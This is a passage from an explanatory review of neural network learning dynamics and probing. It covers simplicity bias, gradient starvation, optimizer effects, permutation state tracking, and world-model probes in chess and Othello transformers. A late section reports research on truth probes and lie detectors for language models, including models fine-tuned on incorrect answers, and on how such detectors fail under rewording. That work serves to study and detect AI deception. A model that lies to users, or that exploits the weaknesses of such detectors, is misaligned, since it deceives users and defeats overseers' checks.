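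In this network, the two contributions grow in a fixed ratio. Adding a layer can make the network learn the stronger feature clearly before the weaker one. Suppose each feature has its own path through two weights, which the network multiplies together, and each product starts at 0.001. The change in each weight is now also proportional to the other weight on its path, so each product grows by a percentage of its current size, and that percentage is three times as large for x₁ as for x₂. By the time the prediction is right, the product for x₁ has grown about 330-fold and the product for x₂ only about sevenfold, so x₁, the stronger feature, supplies more than 99% of the answer.

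*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a version of this effect in which the features differ in frequency. If one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some, the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) analysed the effect for cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification. Under cross-entropy, an example's influence on the parameters is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong answer. An example whose correct answer gets 99% probability therefore has a fiftieth of the influence of one whose correct answer gets 50%. The paper defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first would reduce the trained network's response to the second. It proves that this happens when two features differ in strength and the sets of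 examples they appear in overlap slightly. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its parameters.

A small experiment in the same paper shows that a slight change in the data can make a network ignore a feature it would otherwise use. The researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift left just enough room for a straight line, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training and several standard changes to the training method did not restore the curve, but a penalty on large outputs did. The penalty stops a network from becoming very confident based on one feature, which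 leaves some error for the others to reduce.

Starvation is most severe when the stronger feature leaves no error to correct. If x₁ were sometimes wrong and x₂ could correct it, a linear network would keep adjusting both weights until it found the best combination. This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks had little shortcut bias, since neither of their features was always right. This reasoning doesn't explain why Shah and colleagues' networks relied only on a simple feature that was sometimes wrong.

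Easy examples can also interfere with learning hard ones that require different features. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, trained an image network on two equally large groups of photographs. The network had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals in one group and medium-sized mammals from carnivores, a harder task, in the other. It reached perfect training accuracy on both groups, but the accuracy gap between them on new photographs was larger than when a separate network learned each group.

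### From simple functions to complex ones

In 2019, *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* proposed that networks learn increasingly complex functions as they train. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, updates a network using a small random batch of examples at each step. The experiments compared a deep image network with shallower ones. Early in training, a shallow network's predictions contained almost all the information about the right answer that the deep network's predictions did. Later the deep network did better but kept what it had in common with the shallow one. This leaves open the possibility that an early rule still influences a finished network on unfamiliar inputs. The paper stated its general claim as a conjecture because the right measure of complexity was unclear.

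Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, call a function simple if the architecture can express it with few units. The units are neurons in a basic layered network and attention heads in a transformer, where each head sets how much one position in a sequence draws on the others. In a network of ReLU neurons, a simpler function has fewer kinks.

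One explanation of learning order starts with a small network that has reached the best solution it can express. Adding a unit whose weights are all zero changes neither the function the network computes nor its zero gradient. This point is called a saddle if moving the new unit's weights could reduce the error. A wide network therefore has saddles corresponding to the solutions of narrower networks. When the initial weights are small, training can pass close to these saddles in order, from one effective unit to two and so on. The error stays nearly level around each saddle and then drops sharply.

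Units come into use one at a time for different reasons in different architectures. In linear networks, the directions most strongly correlated with the target grow fastest, through the compound growth described above. In a simplified form of attention, random differences between the heads' initial weights give one head a lead. If the weaker direction predicts a part of the target that the stronger one doesn't, that part of the error remains, and the network learns the weaker direction later. Starvation occurs only when both directions would reduce the same error.

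This theory does not yet cover the networks people use most. The same architectures can train smoothly, without stages, if their initial weights are different. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that proofs exist for linear networks and some two-layer ones, but that the full course of training in deeper networks is an open problem. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), nobody has fully established how this process relates to the way attention heads specialise in realistic transformers.

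The evidence on learning order in language models is mostly about the statistics of text. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training, cites studies in which models' predictions first matched overall word frequencies, and in which models learned early which words tend to follow others. It also suggests a different reading, that networks may just learn the most frequent patterns first, and that these happen to be simple in our data.

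### The optimizer changes the order

Networks learn one feature at a time partly because of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, a fast optimizer that developers have used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Muon is designed to make every direction of an update equally large, so strong and weak features grow at the same rate.

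In one experiment, each image contained a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position also gave the answer. A network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than one trained with Muon, which used the pixel early. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the result reversed, because SGD learns the strongest feature first and the pixel was now stronger than the digit. Learning the strongest feature first therefore helps if that feature is reliable but hurts if it is a proxy.

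In an experiment closer to the question of world representations, a linear network received the numbers 1 to 4 from seven sources, each with its own code, and had to send the corresponding vector to one of seven outputs. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and output. When trained with SGD, the network also answered correctly on the other 35, so it had found the structure that all the sources shared. With a simplified version of Muon, it fitted the 14 pairings perfectly but memorised them separately. A gradual increase in complexity can thus produce a shared representation that faster training does not, at least in a system this small.

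The scale of the initial weights and the choice of optimizer also affect how well a network generalizes. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image networks using SGD with a low learning rate, varying only the scale of the initial weights. All the networks fitted the training data, but their accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%. With the Adam optimizer, the range was only about four percentage points. Training can also end before a network learns the harder features. This largely explains why Paren's transformers often did worse with more distinct examples. Within a fixed number of updates, even their training accuracy stayed low.

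### Tracking three objects

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) gives the clearest case of learning order in a state-tracking task. Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models to follow a set of objects through a series of rearrangements, called permutations, and to give the arrangement after each one. The state is the arrangement, so the experimenters always know it exactly.

Every permutation is a combination of swaps of two objects. It is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise. Moving the first of three objects to the end takes two swaps, for example, so it is even. Suppose the objects start in the order ABC and go through four rearrangements:

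| Action | Odd or even | Arrangement | Odd actions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the first two | odd | BAC | 1 |
| Swap the last two | odd | BCA | 2 |
| Move the first to the end | even | CAB | 2 |
| Swap the first and last | odd | BAC | 3 |

The table works through the actions one by one. A transformer that did this would need a layer for each action, and the training sequences had 100 actions. The models learned one of two faster methods instead.

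The **associative algorithm** combines neighbouring actions before applying them. The first two actions combine into "move the first to the end", and the last two into "swap the last two". Combining those gives "swap the first two", which correctly turns ABC into BAC. Four actions take two rounds of combining, and each further round doubles the number of actions the algorithm can handle, so seven rounds are enough for 100 actions.

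The **parity-associative algorithm** first counts the odd actions. There are three, so the final arrangement must be odd, which leaves BAC, ACB and CBA. The network then works out the rest by combining neighbouring actions. In one version of this step, it sorts the six arrangements into pairs that differ by a swap of the first two objects: ABC with BAC, BCA with CBA, and CAB with ACB. Here the answer is in the first pair, so it must be BAC, the odd arrangement of the two.

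The previous section used the parity of a string of bits as a standard example of a hard feature. Here parity is the easy feature, because the alternative is to track the entire arrangement. It is not a proxy, since it is correct for every sequence, but it describes the state only partially.

### Telling the two algorithms apart

Both kinds of model predict the arrangement almost perfectly on sequences like those in training. Li, Guo and Andreas worked out what results each algorithm would produce in several tests, so that they could tell which one a model had learned.

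One test was a probe for parity, and another was a causal intervention called activation patching. The patching test used two sequences that differed only in the first action and therefore ended in different arrangements. It ran the model on one sequence but replaced some of its activations, from the first position up to a chosen one, with those from the other sequence. If this changed the answer to match the other sequence, the replaced activations still held information that the model needed. In both kinds of model, the stretch that had to be replaced to change the answer grew rapidly with depth, as one would expect if each layer combined longer groups of actions. But in the parity-associative models, replacing activations for only part of the sequence after the first few layers often produced an answer with the wrong parity, because the model had already computed parity separately.

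| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for parity | Works only at the last layer, or at none | Works from an early layer |
| Attention heads | None that single out odd actions | Some early heads attend mainly to odd actions |
| Order of learning | Parity and arrangement together | Parity first, then arrangement |
| Longer sequences | Both fail at the same length | Arrangement fails first, parity later |

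Models that matched one algorithm under probing always matched the same one under patching. The researchers found no evidence that any model worked through the actions one at a time or computed the whole answer in a fixed number of layers. A model that implements an algorithm must produce that algorithm's pattern of results, but they caution that a model showing that pattern might be doing something more complicated.

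Models of both kinds were accurate up to about the length they had trained on and then failed abruptly. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences, and they tended to learn faster and reach a lower error. In the parity-associative models, the weak part was the step that works out the rest of the arrangement, which Li, Guo and Andreas suspect relies on heuristics or memorisation. These models predicted parity, the easy feature, accurately on longer sequences than they did the full answer. Learning parity first may have left them with a harder or less natural problem to solve afterwards, but the experiments don't show that this is why they generalised worse.

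### What decides which algorithm a model learns

Architecture and starting parameters had the most effect on which algorithm a model learned, while model size made little difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had previously trained on ordinary text. Pythia models, another family of language models, tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had trained on text and the parity-associative one if they had not. Sometimes changing the order of the training examples was enough to change which algorithm a model learned.

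Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Models first trained to predict only the parity then learned the parity-associative algorithm, including Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models first trained on next-token prediction with artificial documents, in which certain permutations were more likely under each topic, always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on random sequences had no effect, so the content of the earlier training mattered. Starting with short sequences and gradually lengthening them also had no clear effect, as two of five GPT-2 models learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one.

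This is stronger evidence than a learning curve alone, because the researchers changed what the models learned first and the final algorithm changed with it. It also fits with *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), which shows that networks trained on a broader class of such tasks learn the mathematical components of the answer one after another, starting with the most important. But models don't always need to learn an easy feature first, since the associative models solved the same task without learning parity ahead of the rest.

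### Two meanings of "shortcut"

The associative algorithm resembles a construction in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023). An automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for how each input changes the state. The three objects form an automaton with six states, and its inputs are the permutations.

In the title, "shortcut" means a computation with far fewer layers than the automaton has steps. Li, Guo and Andreas describe the number of layers as growing only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. A transformer using such a shortcut still tracks the state, and its answer is exact for every sequence that the available layers can cover, however unusual the sequence is. A shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, such as using an object's location to identify its shape, can be wrong on a sequence or image of any size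 once the correlation it relies on breaks.

A trained transformer may still fail on long sequences because it has too few layers or learned the computation imperfectly, so the failure is not evidence that it used a proxy. A network that takes one step per input could also apply the wrong rule at every step, so the number of steps does not show whether the rule is correct.

### Features that are learned equally well but encoded unequally

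Learning order can also affect a network's activations when the final computation is the same. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on strings of 32 bits to give two separate answers, an easy one that copied one bit and a hard one that was the parity of four other bits. Because each answer had its own output, neither could replace the other. The networks learned to compute both perfectly on new strings.

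Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (*Representation biases*, 2025) then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. Variance measures how much the activations differ between inputs. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance, and the hard feature only about 5%.

This is possible because a signal's size need not match its importance. Suppose one activation is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and another is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The easy feature then accounts for 90% of their combined variance, but the next layer can multiply the second activation by three and use both equally well.

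To test whether learning order caused the difference, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained some networks on the hard feature first. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap also arose partly because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each using different intermediate patterns of the four bits. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to any of these patterns, the gap disappeared. A feature present in only 10% of the strings also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

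The bias towards easy features also appeared in transformers and some image networks, but it was not universal. ResNets, a common type of image network, encoded shape more strongly than colour in one task, even though they learned colour first. In simple networks, combining the Adam optimizer with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, could slightly favour the hard feature. Which feature dominates can also depend on the layer. In transformers that answered questions about strings of nested brackets, the maximum nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the part that reads the input, but the type of the first bracket, a much simpler feature, explained more close to the output.

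### When the largest signal is misleading

Many methods for examining a network start with whatever varies most in its activations. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions with the greatest variance, and researchers often plot only the first two. In the networks trained on copying and parity, such a plot showed two neat clusters that depended only on the easy feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann then kept only the leading components. With two components, a network still gave the easy answer perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

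Someone who saw only the plot could reasonably conclude that the network relied on the easy feature and had never learned the hard one. The same mistake is possible with a proxy and a state. A network might compute both the total and the lowest running count of a bracket string. If the total accounted for most of the variance, the network could appear to use only the equal-numbers rule.

Representational similarity analysis, a way of comparing networks, has a similar problem. It treats two networks as alike if pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other. By this measure, networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard feature did not look especially similar to each other. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers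 use to break a network's activations into interpretable parts, may have the same bias, because their training favors reconstructing the largest signals.

Causal interventions help only partly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann showed that changing the activations along either feature's direction could reverse the corresponding answer without affecting the other, and that the hard feature needed a smaller change. But they knew which two features to look for. An experimenter who chooses what to change by looking for the largest signals can confirm that the easy feature matters but miss the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that a strong intervention on one feature can mask the effect of another.

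The difference in variance can also affect systems built on the network. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained new classifiers on the networks' activations and found that they relied more on the easy feature when both features were equally and highly predictive of the label. A system built on a network that computes the state correctly could therefore still rely more on a proxy. A feature's small share of the variance is weak evidence about whether the original network computes it, so it is better to test for the feature directly if the experimenter knows what to look for.

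## Decodability: what a probe shows

Researchers can test whether a network encodes a feature by training a probe to predict the feature from the network's activations while keeping the network's parameters fixed. But a probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the network learned, and the network may not use the information the probe extracts.

### Reading a chessboard

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human chess games. The networks received only text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without a board or rules. The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, because in a random sample of 100 games it played, every game had departed from the training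 data by the tenth turn.

To test whether the network tracked the position, Karvonen trained a separate linear probe for each square of the board. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on 10,000 games that were not in its training data, and record the 512 activations at a chosen layer for each move.
2. Work out the true position after each move, and label the square with one of 13 possible contents: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player.
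3. Have the probe compute 13 weighted sums of the activations, one for each possible content, and turn them into probabilities. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right content. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 50% and 0.01 if it is 99%.
4. Run the network on another 10,000 games, and count how often the probe gives the highest probability to the right content.

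The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Testing a probe on examples it wasn't fitted to is essential because a linear probe can fit a small set of examples whatever their labels are. A weighted sum of 512 activations, plus a constant, can generally split 513 examples into any two groups.

### What the accuracy has to beat

Even on new games, the probe's 99.6% accuracy is hard to interpret by itself. At least half the squares of a chessboard are always empty, and many pieces stay on their starting squares for much of the game, so a probe could do fairly well by giving each square its usual content. Karvonen therefore trained the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters, and it classified 74.7% of squares correctly. Training the network reduced the probe's errors from about 25% of squares to 0.4%, which is more informative than the accuracy alone.

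The difference is larger for individual pieces. The F1 score has a maximum of 1 and is lowered by both missed pieces and false detections. For the opponent's bishops, it was 0.996 with the trained network and 0.480 with the untrained one. Karvonen also trained probes to tell strong players from weak ones, and these were right 90.5% of the time with the trained network and 69.3% with the untrained one. An untrained network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still find useful patterns in the network's activations.

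Another control is to train the probe on the network's input. This tests whether the representation is "learned" in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense, which requires that no equally simple function could read the state directly from the input. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, ran this control on a 12-layer chess transformer. A probe on the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, classified 78% of squares correctly. Accuracy rose to 95% in layers six to eight and was 94% at the last layer.

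This was a lenient control, because the embedding at each point contains only the latest token and its position in the sequence. A stricter control would give the probe every move so far. Decoding the board with a linear probe should still be difficult, because the notation in this experiment records only the squares a piece leaves and enters. After the move "e2e4", the piece that lands on e4 is whichever one stood on e2, and that depends on earlier moves.

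The third control, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 as a "control task", tests how much the probe can learn by itself. The labels are random but consistent. For example, we could assign each possible chess move a random number from 1 to 13 and train a probe to predict the number of the latest move. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to encode these numbers, so the probe has to learn the assignment. If this probe is nearly as accurate on new games as the board probe, the board probe's accuracy may also be due to its own capacity. Shuffling the labels separately for each example is a different check, because it leaves nothing to learn. Accuracy above chance on new examples would then indicate a fault in the experiment.

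When a probe fails to find an answer in a model's activations, researchers need to know whether it could have detected the answer if it were there. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this by adding an artificial signal for the right answer to a language model's activations. Their probe could detect the signal at a tenth of its full strength, but the model might encode the answer in another form that the probe could miss.

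### Two errors

A probe that passes these controls can still find a state the network does not use. Ordinary training adjusts a network according to its outputs and doesn't require it to erase information it no longer needs. Information the network computed for another purpose, or copied from the input, can therefore remain readable in later layers.

In an early example from image classification, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took networks that relied too much on proxies, such as the background in photographs of birds. They retrained only the last layer, using a small set of images in which the proxy no longer predicted the answer, and the networks became much less dependent on it. Since the last layer is linear, retraining it amounts to training a linear probe on the layer before. The reliable feature was already decodable, but the original last layer gave it too little weight.

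The opposite error is to miss a state that the network encodes in another form. Researchers found that a network trained on Othello represents each piece as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is. Suppose a chess network does the same. A piece is then white if it is "mine" on White's turn or "yours" on Black's turn. The colour depends on whether two bits agree, which no weighted sum of the two can compute. A linear probe for "white" could therefore fail even though the activations contain enough information to work out the colour. To avoid this, Karvonen used the labels "mine" and "yours" and trained separate probes for White's and Black's moves.

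A more powerful probe could combine the two bits, but it would also be more capable of computing the state on its own.

A probe can also read something that merely coincides with its label. Han and colleagues studied this in language models that wrote out their reasoning about puzzles with several candidate answers. One token before a model wrote its final answer, a probe could identify that answer 85.7% of the time. But just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time and the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. The probe may have been reading the next word rather than a decision the model had reached. In another model, tested with different questions and a different probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate.

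### Chess models that break the rules

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) compared what probes find in chess models with how those models play. They trained 24 transformers, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, using six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess engine Stockfish, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

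Half the models learned to predict the next token, and the other half learned to assign equal probability to every legal continuation. Some models in each half also trained jointly with a linear board probe, so their training objective included reducing the probe's errors.

On new games from the same sources, the models trained on the two smallest datasets chose legal moves about 95% to 97% of the time, and those trained on the three largest did so between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. But Balogh and Jelasity wanted to know whether any model was sound, meaning that it chooses a legal move in every unfinished position that legal play can reach.

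They searched for exceptions with an adversary that plays White against the model and always moves legally. On each turn, it finds the legal move a and illegal reply b with the highest M(b | s, a), the probability the model gives to b after the game so far, s, and the move a. It then plays a. The adversary succeeds if the model ever makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over.

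The researchers tested each model in 1,000 games. The games normally began with ten moves from a training game, but began with random legal moves in a further test of the Lichess models. The table compares two models trained on next-token prediction.

| Training data and opening | Success with random legal moves | Success with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million random games, familiar opening | 67.3% | 97.2% |
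| Lichess games, familiar opening | 10.7% | 38–39% |
| Lichess games, 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| Lichess games, 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| Lichess games, 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The two models had almost the same legal-move rate on ordinary games, 99.86% and 99.85%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the Lichess model seemed safer because it had learned to play good moves, which kept its games close to those in its training data. Random openings removed that advantage.

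None of the 24 models was sound, and neither were another 24 built on the LLaMA architecture. Some of the failures were false endings, which break the rules but are less clearly mistakes about where the pieces are. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the adversary provoked a false ending in 50.2% of games and an illegal move in 44.5%.

The model with the 99.98% legal-move rate, trained on Lichess games to predict all legal continuations, failed in 91.4% of games against an opponent that played random legal moves. Many models of this kind became very unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models lack an abstract representation of the board. But these GPT-2 models learn a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusted the vectors for later places. Those untrained vectors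 could disrupt a model that had tracked the board well until then.

### Does the board affect the move?

Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes on each model's last layer and concluded that the boards they extracted have "no causal role in next token prediction in most of the models". They had four main pieces of evidence:

- An adversary that chose moves to increase the probe's errors was often weak. Against the Lichess model in the table, it succeeded in only about 6% of games, fewer than random moves did.
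- Joint training made the board almost perfectly decodable in the models with the largest datasets, but it barely improved their play. The main adversary still succeeded in about 35% of games against the Lichess model trained jointly on next-token prediction.
- When the adversary that targeted the probe did provoke an illegal move from these models, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too. Only 2% to 19% of such moves would have been legal there.
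- The board probe and the move predictor were sensitive to different changes in the activations. For each one, the researchers calculated the gradient, the direction of change that would increase its error fastest. The average cosine distance between the two gradients was between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means that they are at right angles.

The illegal moves show that a decodable, correct board isn't enough for legal play. The model may still use the board, but badly, like Yetman's driver, who has an accurate map but often turns the wrong way. The mistakes fit this explanation. The most common ones included trying to move a piece that could not move and jumping over other pieces, which could come from either a wrong board or a failure to apply the rules. Moving an opponent's piece or a piece from an empty square would clearly suggest a wrong board.

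The gradients are weaker evidence than they seem because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space, the size of these models' last layer, are nearly always close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about ±1/√768, or ±0.036, which gives a cosine distance between 0.964 and 1.036. The measurements suggest that the two predictors read mostly unrelated directions, but a model could still have computed both from the same board in an earlier layer. Averaging can also hide a relationship, because gradients that align in some positions and oppose each other in others would average to a right angle.

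The biggest limitation is that the probes read only the last layer. After that layer, the model computes just one set of weighted sums to score its next token, so any longer calculation from the board to a legal move must already have happened. A board that is still readable there could be left over from that calculation. Reading it, or training the model to make it clearer, would not show whether earlier layers had used it.

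Karvonen's experiments support this explanation. After finding a piece that the network was about to move, Karvonen subtracted the probe's vector for that piece from the activations, leaving the written record unchanged. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because it kept trying to move it. With edits at several layers, 92.0% were legal. For the smaller, 8-layer network, Karvonen also edited one layer at a time:

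| Edited layer | Moves legal on the edited board |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 7.7% |
| Layer 2 | 23.0% |
| Layer 3 | 47.6% |
| Layer 4 | 73.4% |
| Layer 5 | 85.5% |
| Layer 6 | 77.2% |
| Layer 7 | 56.8% |
| Layer 8 | 42.5% |

Without any edit, this network made moves that were legal on the changed board 41.0% of the time. An edit at the last layer barely changed that rate, while one at the fifth layer was very effective. An experimenter who tested only the last layer could have concluded that the board had no effect on the network's moves.

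Davis and colleagues obtained a similar result with their own chess model. Their probe-based edits raised the total probability the model gave to moves that were legal on the changed board from 41.0% to 88.8%. These edits changed the model's first choice 99.95% of the time, compared with 1.25% for random changes of the same size.

These edits seem to have changed how the network treated the deleted piece's square, at least some of the time, rather than only stopping it from moving that piece. Stopping those moves, without changing the network's representation of the board, would have been enough to make most of its remaining moves legal. But after the edits, 92.0% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on the changed board and only 85.4% on the original one, so at least 6.6% were legal only if the piece was gone. For example, another piece might move onto the square it had occupied.

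Karvonen's networks and Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess models learned from largely the same games, but they used different notation and different numbers of layers, so the edits to Karvonen's networks cannot prove that the Lichess models used the board. The edits do make it hard to accept, on evidence from the last layer, the broad claim that the board has no causal role. That evidence is good support for the narrower conclusion that the board decoded by a last-layer probe has little direct effect on the next move. The adversary's success is separate evidence that the models don't apply the rules reliably in every position, regardless of what they encode.

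### Structure learned from a prompt

Language models can also encode a structure they first encounter in a prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) examined three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo 2 model, all with public parameters. They arranged 16 or 25 unrelated words on a line or a square grid without showing the models the arrangement. For a grid, the prompt contained a random walk, in which each word was next to the previous one. For a line, it contained random pairs of neighbours.

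With a long enough prompt, the models' activations generally came to reflect the arrangement. Words closer together on the grid had more similar average activations. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation "inert" in a given context if it can be decoded but plays no causal role in the response.

In one test, the models had to continue the walk with any valid neighbour. They did this reliably when the walk was already written at the start of their reply and they only had to add the next word. They had difficulty when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to start a new reply. Their activations reflected the arrangement as well or slightly better in the second case, so a worse encoding doesn't explain the difference.

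A harder test followed the walk with several examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it. The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4-by-4 grid, they were right about 40% of the time. For a rule that moved only one place, choosing a random neighbour would be right 33% of the time. When the prompt instead listed every word's coordinates, some models were right more than 75% of the time, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The words' activations also reflected the grid less accurately in the examples than in the walk, so the models may have partly lost the encoding by the time they needed it.

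These activations may also be less map-like than the distances suggest. In a random walk, each word is followed by one of its neighbours. If a network only mixed each word's activations with those of the word before it, neighbours would become more similar, even if the network could not work out what lay two places below a word. A control that applied the same mixing to the input would help to distinguish this effect from a learned map.

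Lepori and colleagues gave the harder test to four models that can reason in writing before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Some did fairly well with lines, but accuracy fell sharply with grids. The two Gemini models answered almost perfectly when they received the coordinates. Without access to the models' activations, we can't tell whether the models failed to encode the grid or encoded it but failed to use it. All four date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

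### Do truth probes survive rewording?

Researchers have also trained probes on language models to distinguish true statements from false ones and to detect when a model is lying. Truth is harder to test for than a chess position because it has no short, exact definition that an experimenter can compute. A probe might rely on the style or wording of its training statements instead of their truth.

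The simplest check is to train a probe on one wording and test it on another. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) did this with five language models fine-tuned on wrong answers. A direction in the activations separated honest from dishonest responses almost perfectly on the original questions, with an AUC of at least 0.9997, where 0.5 is chance. On paraphrased questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

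That is strong evidence against the probe but not against the model, which might still encode honesty in a way the probe did not learn. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case where a truth probe fails although truth remains linearly decodable. If the model gives the answer its instructions prescribe in every training example, the probe cannot distinguish truth from the prescribed answer. The probe then has the same problem as a network trained on bracket strings that don't separate the two rules.

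To test the model's encoding more directly, researchers can train a new probe on the changed wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained and tested more than 2,000 probes on ten models, using statements they had altered by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order, translating them into French or Spanish, or negating them. The probes generally separated true from false statements less well as the text became less like the models' training data. This also happened for questions that a model normally answered correctly.

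Negation had little effect, even though earlier probes trained on ordinary statements had failed on negated ones. This suggests those failures came from the probes. Translation did more harm, although the model in that test predicted the translated text at least as well as the original.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is brittle. This is more convincing because nonlinear probes also got worse, as did the models' own answers about whether each statement was true. But the probes read only the activations at the last token of each statement. Changing the word order also changes which word comes last, so some of the information may have been at other tokens. In one family of models, the nonlinear probes were least robust for the largest network, while the models' own answers became slightly more robust with size. Larger networks have more activations for a probe to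 overfit, so overfitting may account for some of the decline in the probes' robustness.

Retraining can also make a method look insensitive to wording. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained separate lie detectors on three versions of a follow-up question, which asked whether the model had lied, been honest or given a truthful answer. Their median balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to lies and honest answers, were similar at 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79. But each detector was trained on only one version, so we can't tell from these results whether it would work on another.

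## Correct content from local rules: Othello and arithmetic

A probe can find an accurate state in a network's activations without showing how the network computed it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model does not specify this either. The network could use a general algorithm, one short procedure that works the same way for every input. Or it could use many local rules, each of which depends on a small part of the input and contributes to a small part of the answer.

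A local rule can be perfectly reliable, although researchers often call a network that uses many such rules a "bag of heuristics". In two-digit addition, the rule "carry one if the units add up to ten or more" depends on only two digits and is always right. The rule "if both numbers are above 50, the answer is above 110" is also local, but it fails for 51 + 52. A collection of local rules gives the same answers as a general algorithm if every rule is right whenever it applies and the rules together cover every case. The collection is a heuristic if it fails either condition on unfamiliar inputs.

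### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Othello starts with two black and two white discs in the centre of an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which may have changed many times during the game.

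In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network learned to predict the next one. It received no board, rules or information about which squares are adjacent. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

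To test for memorisation, the researchers trained another network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. This is good evidence against memorisation but not against local rules. A rule about three or four squares can apply after any opening, and the remaining games probably contained nearly all the same small patterns.

### Reading and editing the board

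Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found the "mine" and "yours" encoding, which linear probes could read with up to 99.6% accuracy, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*.

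Both teams also edited the board state represented in the network's activations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose a disc, adjusted the activations until their probe classified it as the opposite colour, and repeated this at each later layer. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the changed board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it predicted. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a probe's direction to the activations. Their edits left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit.

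The original edits worked even on boards that no legal game could produce, so the network doesn't need a familiar position to find moves. Local rules could explain this too, since an impossible board can still consist of familiar small patterns.

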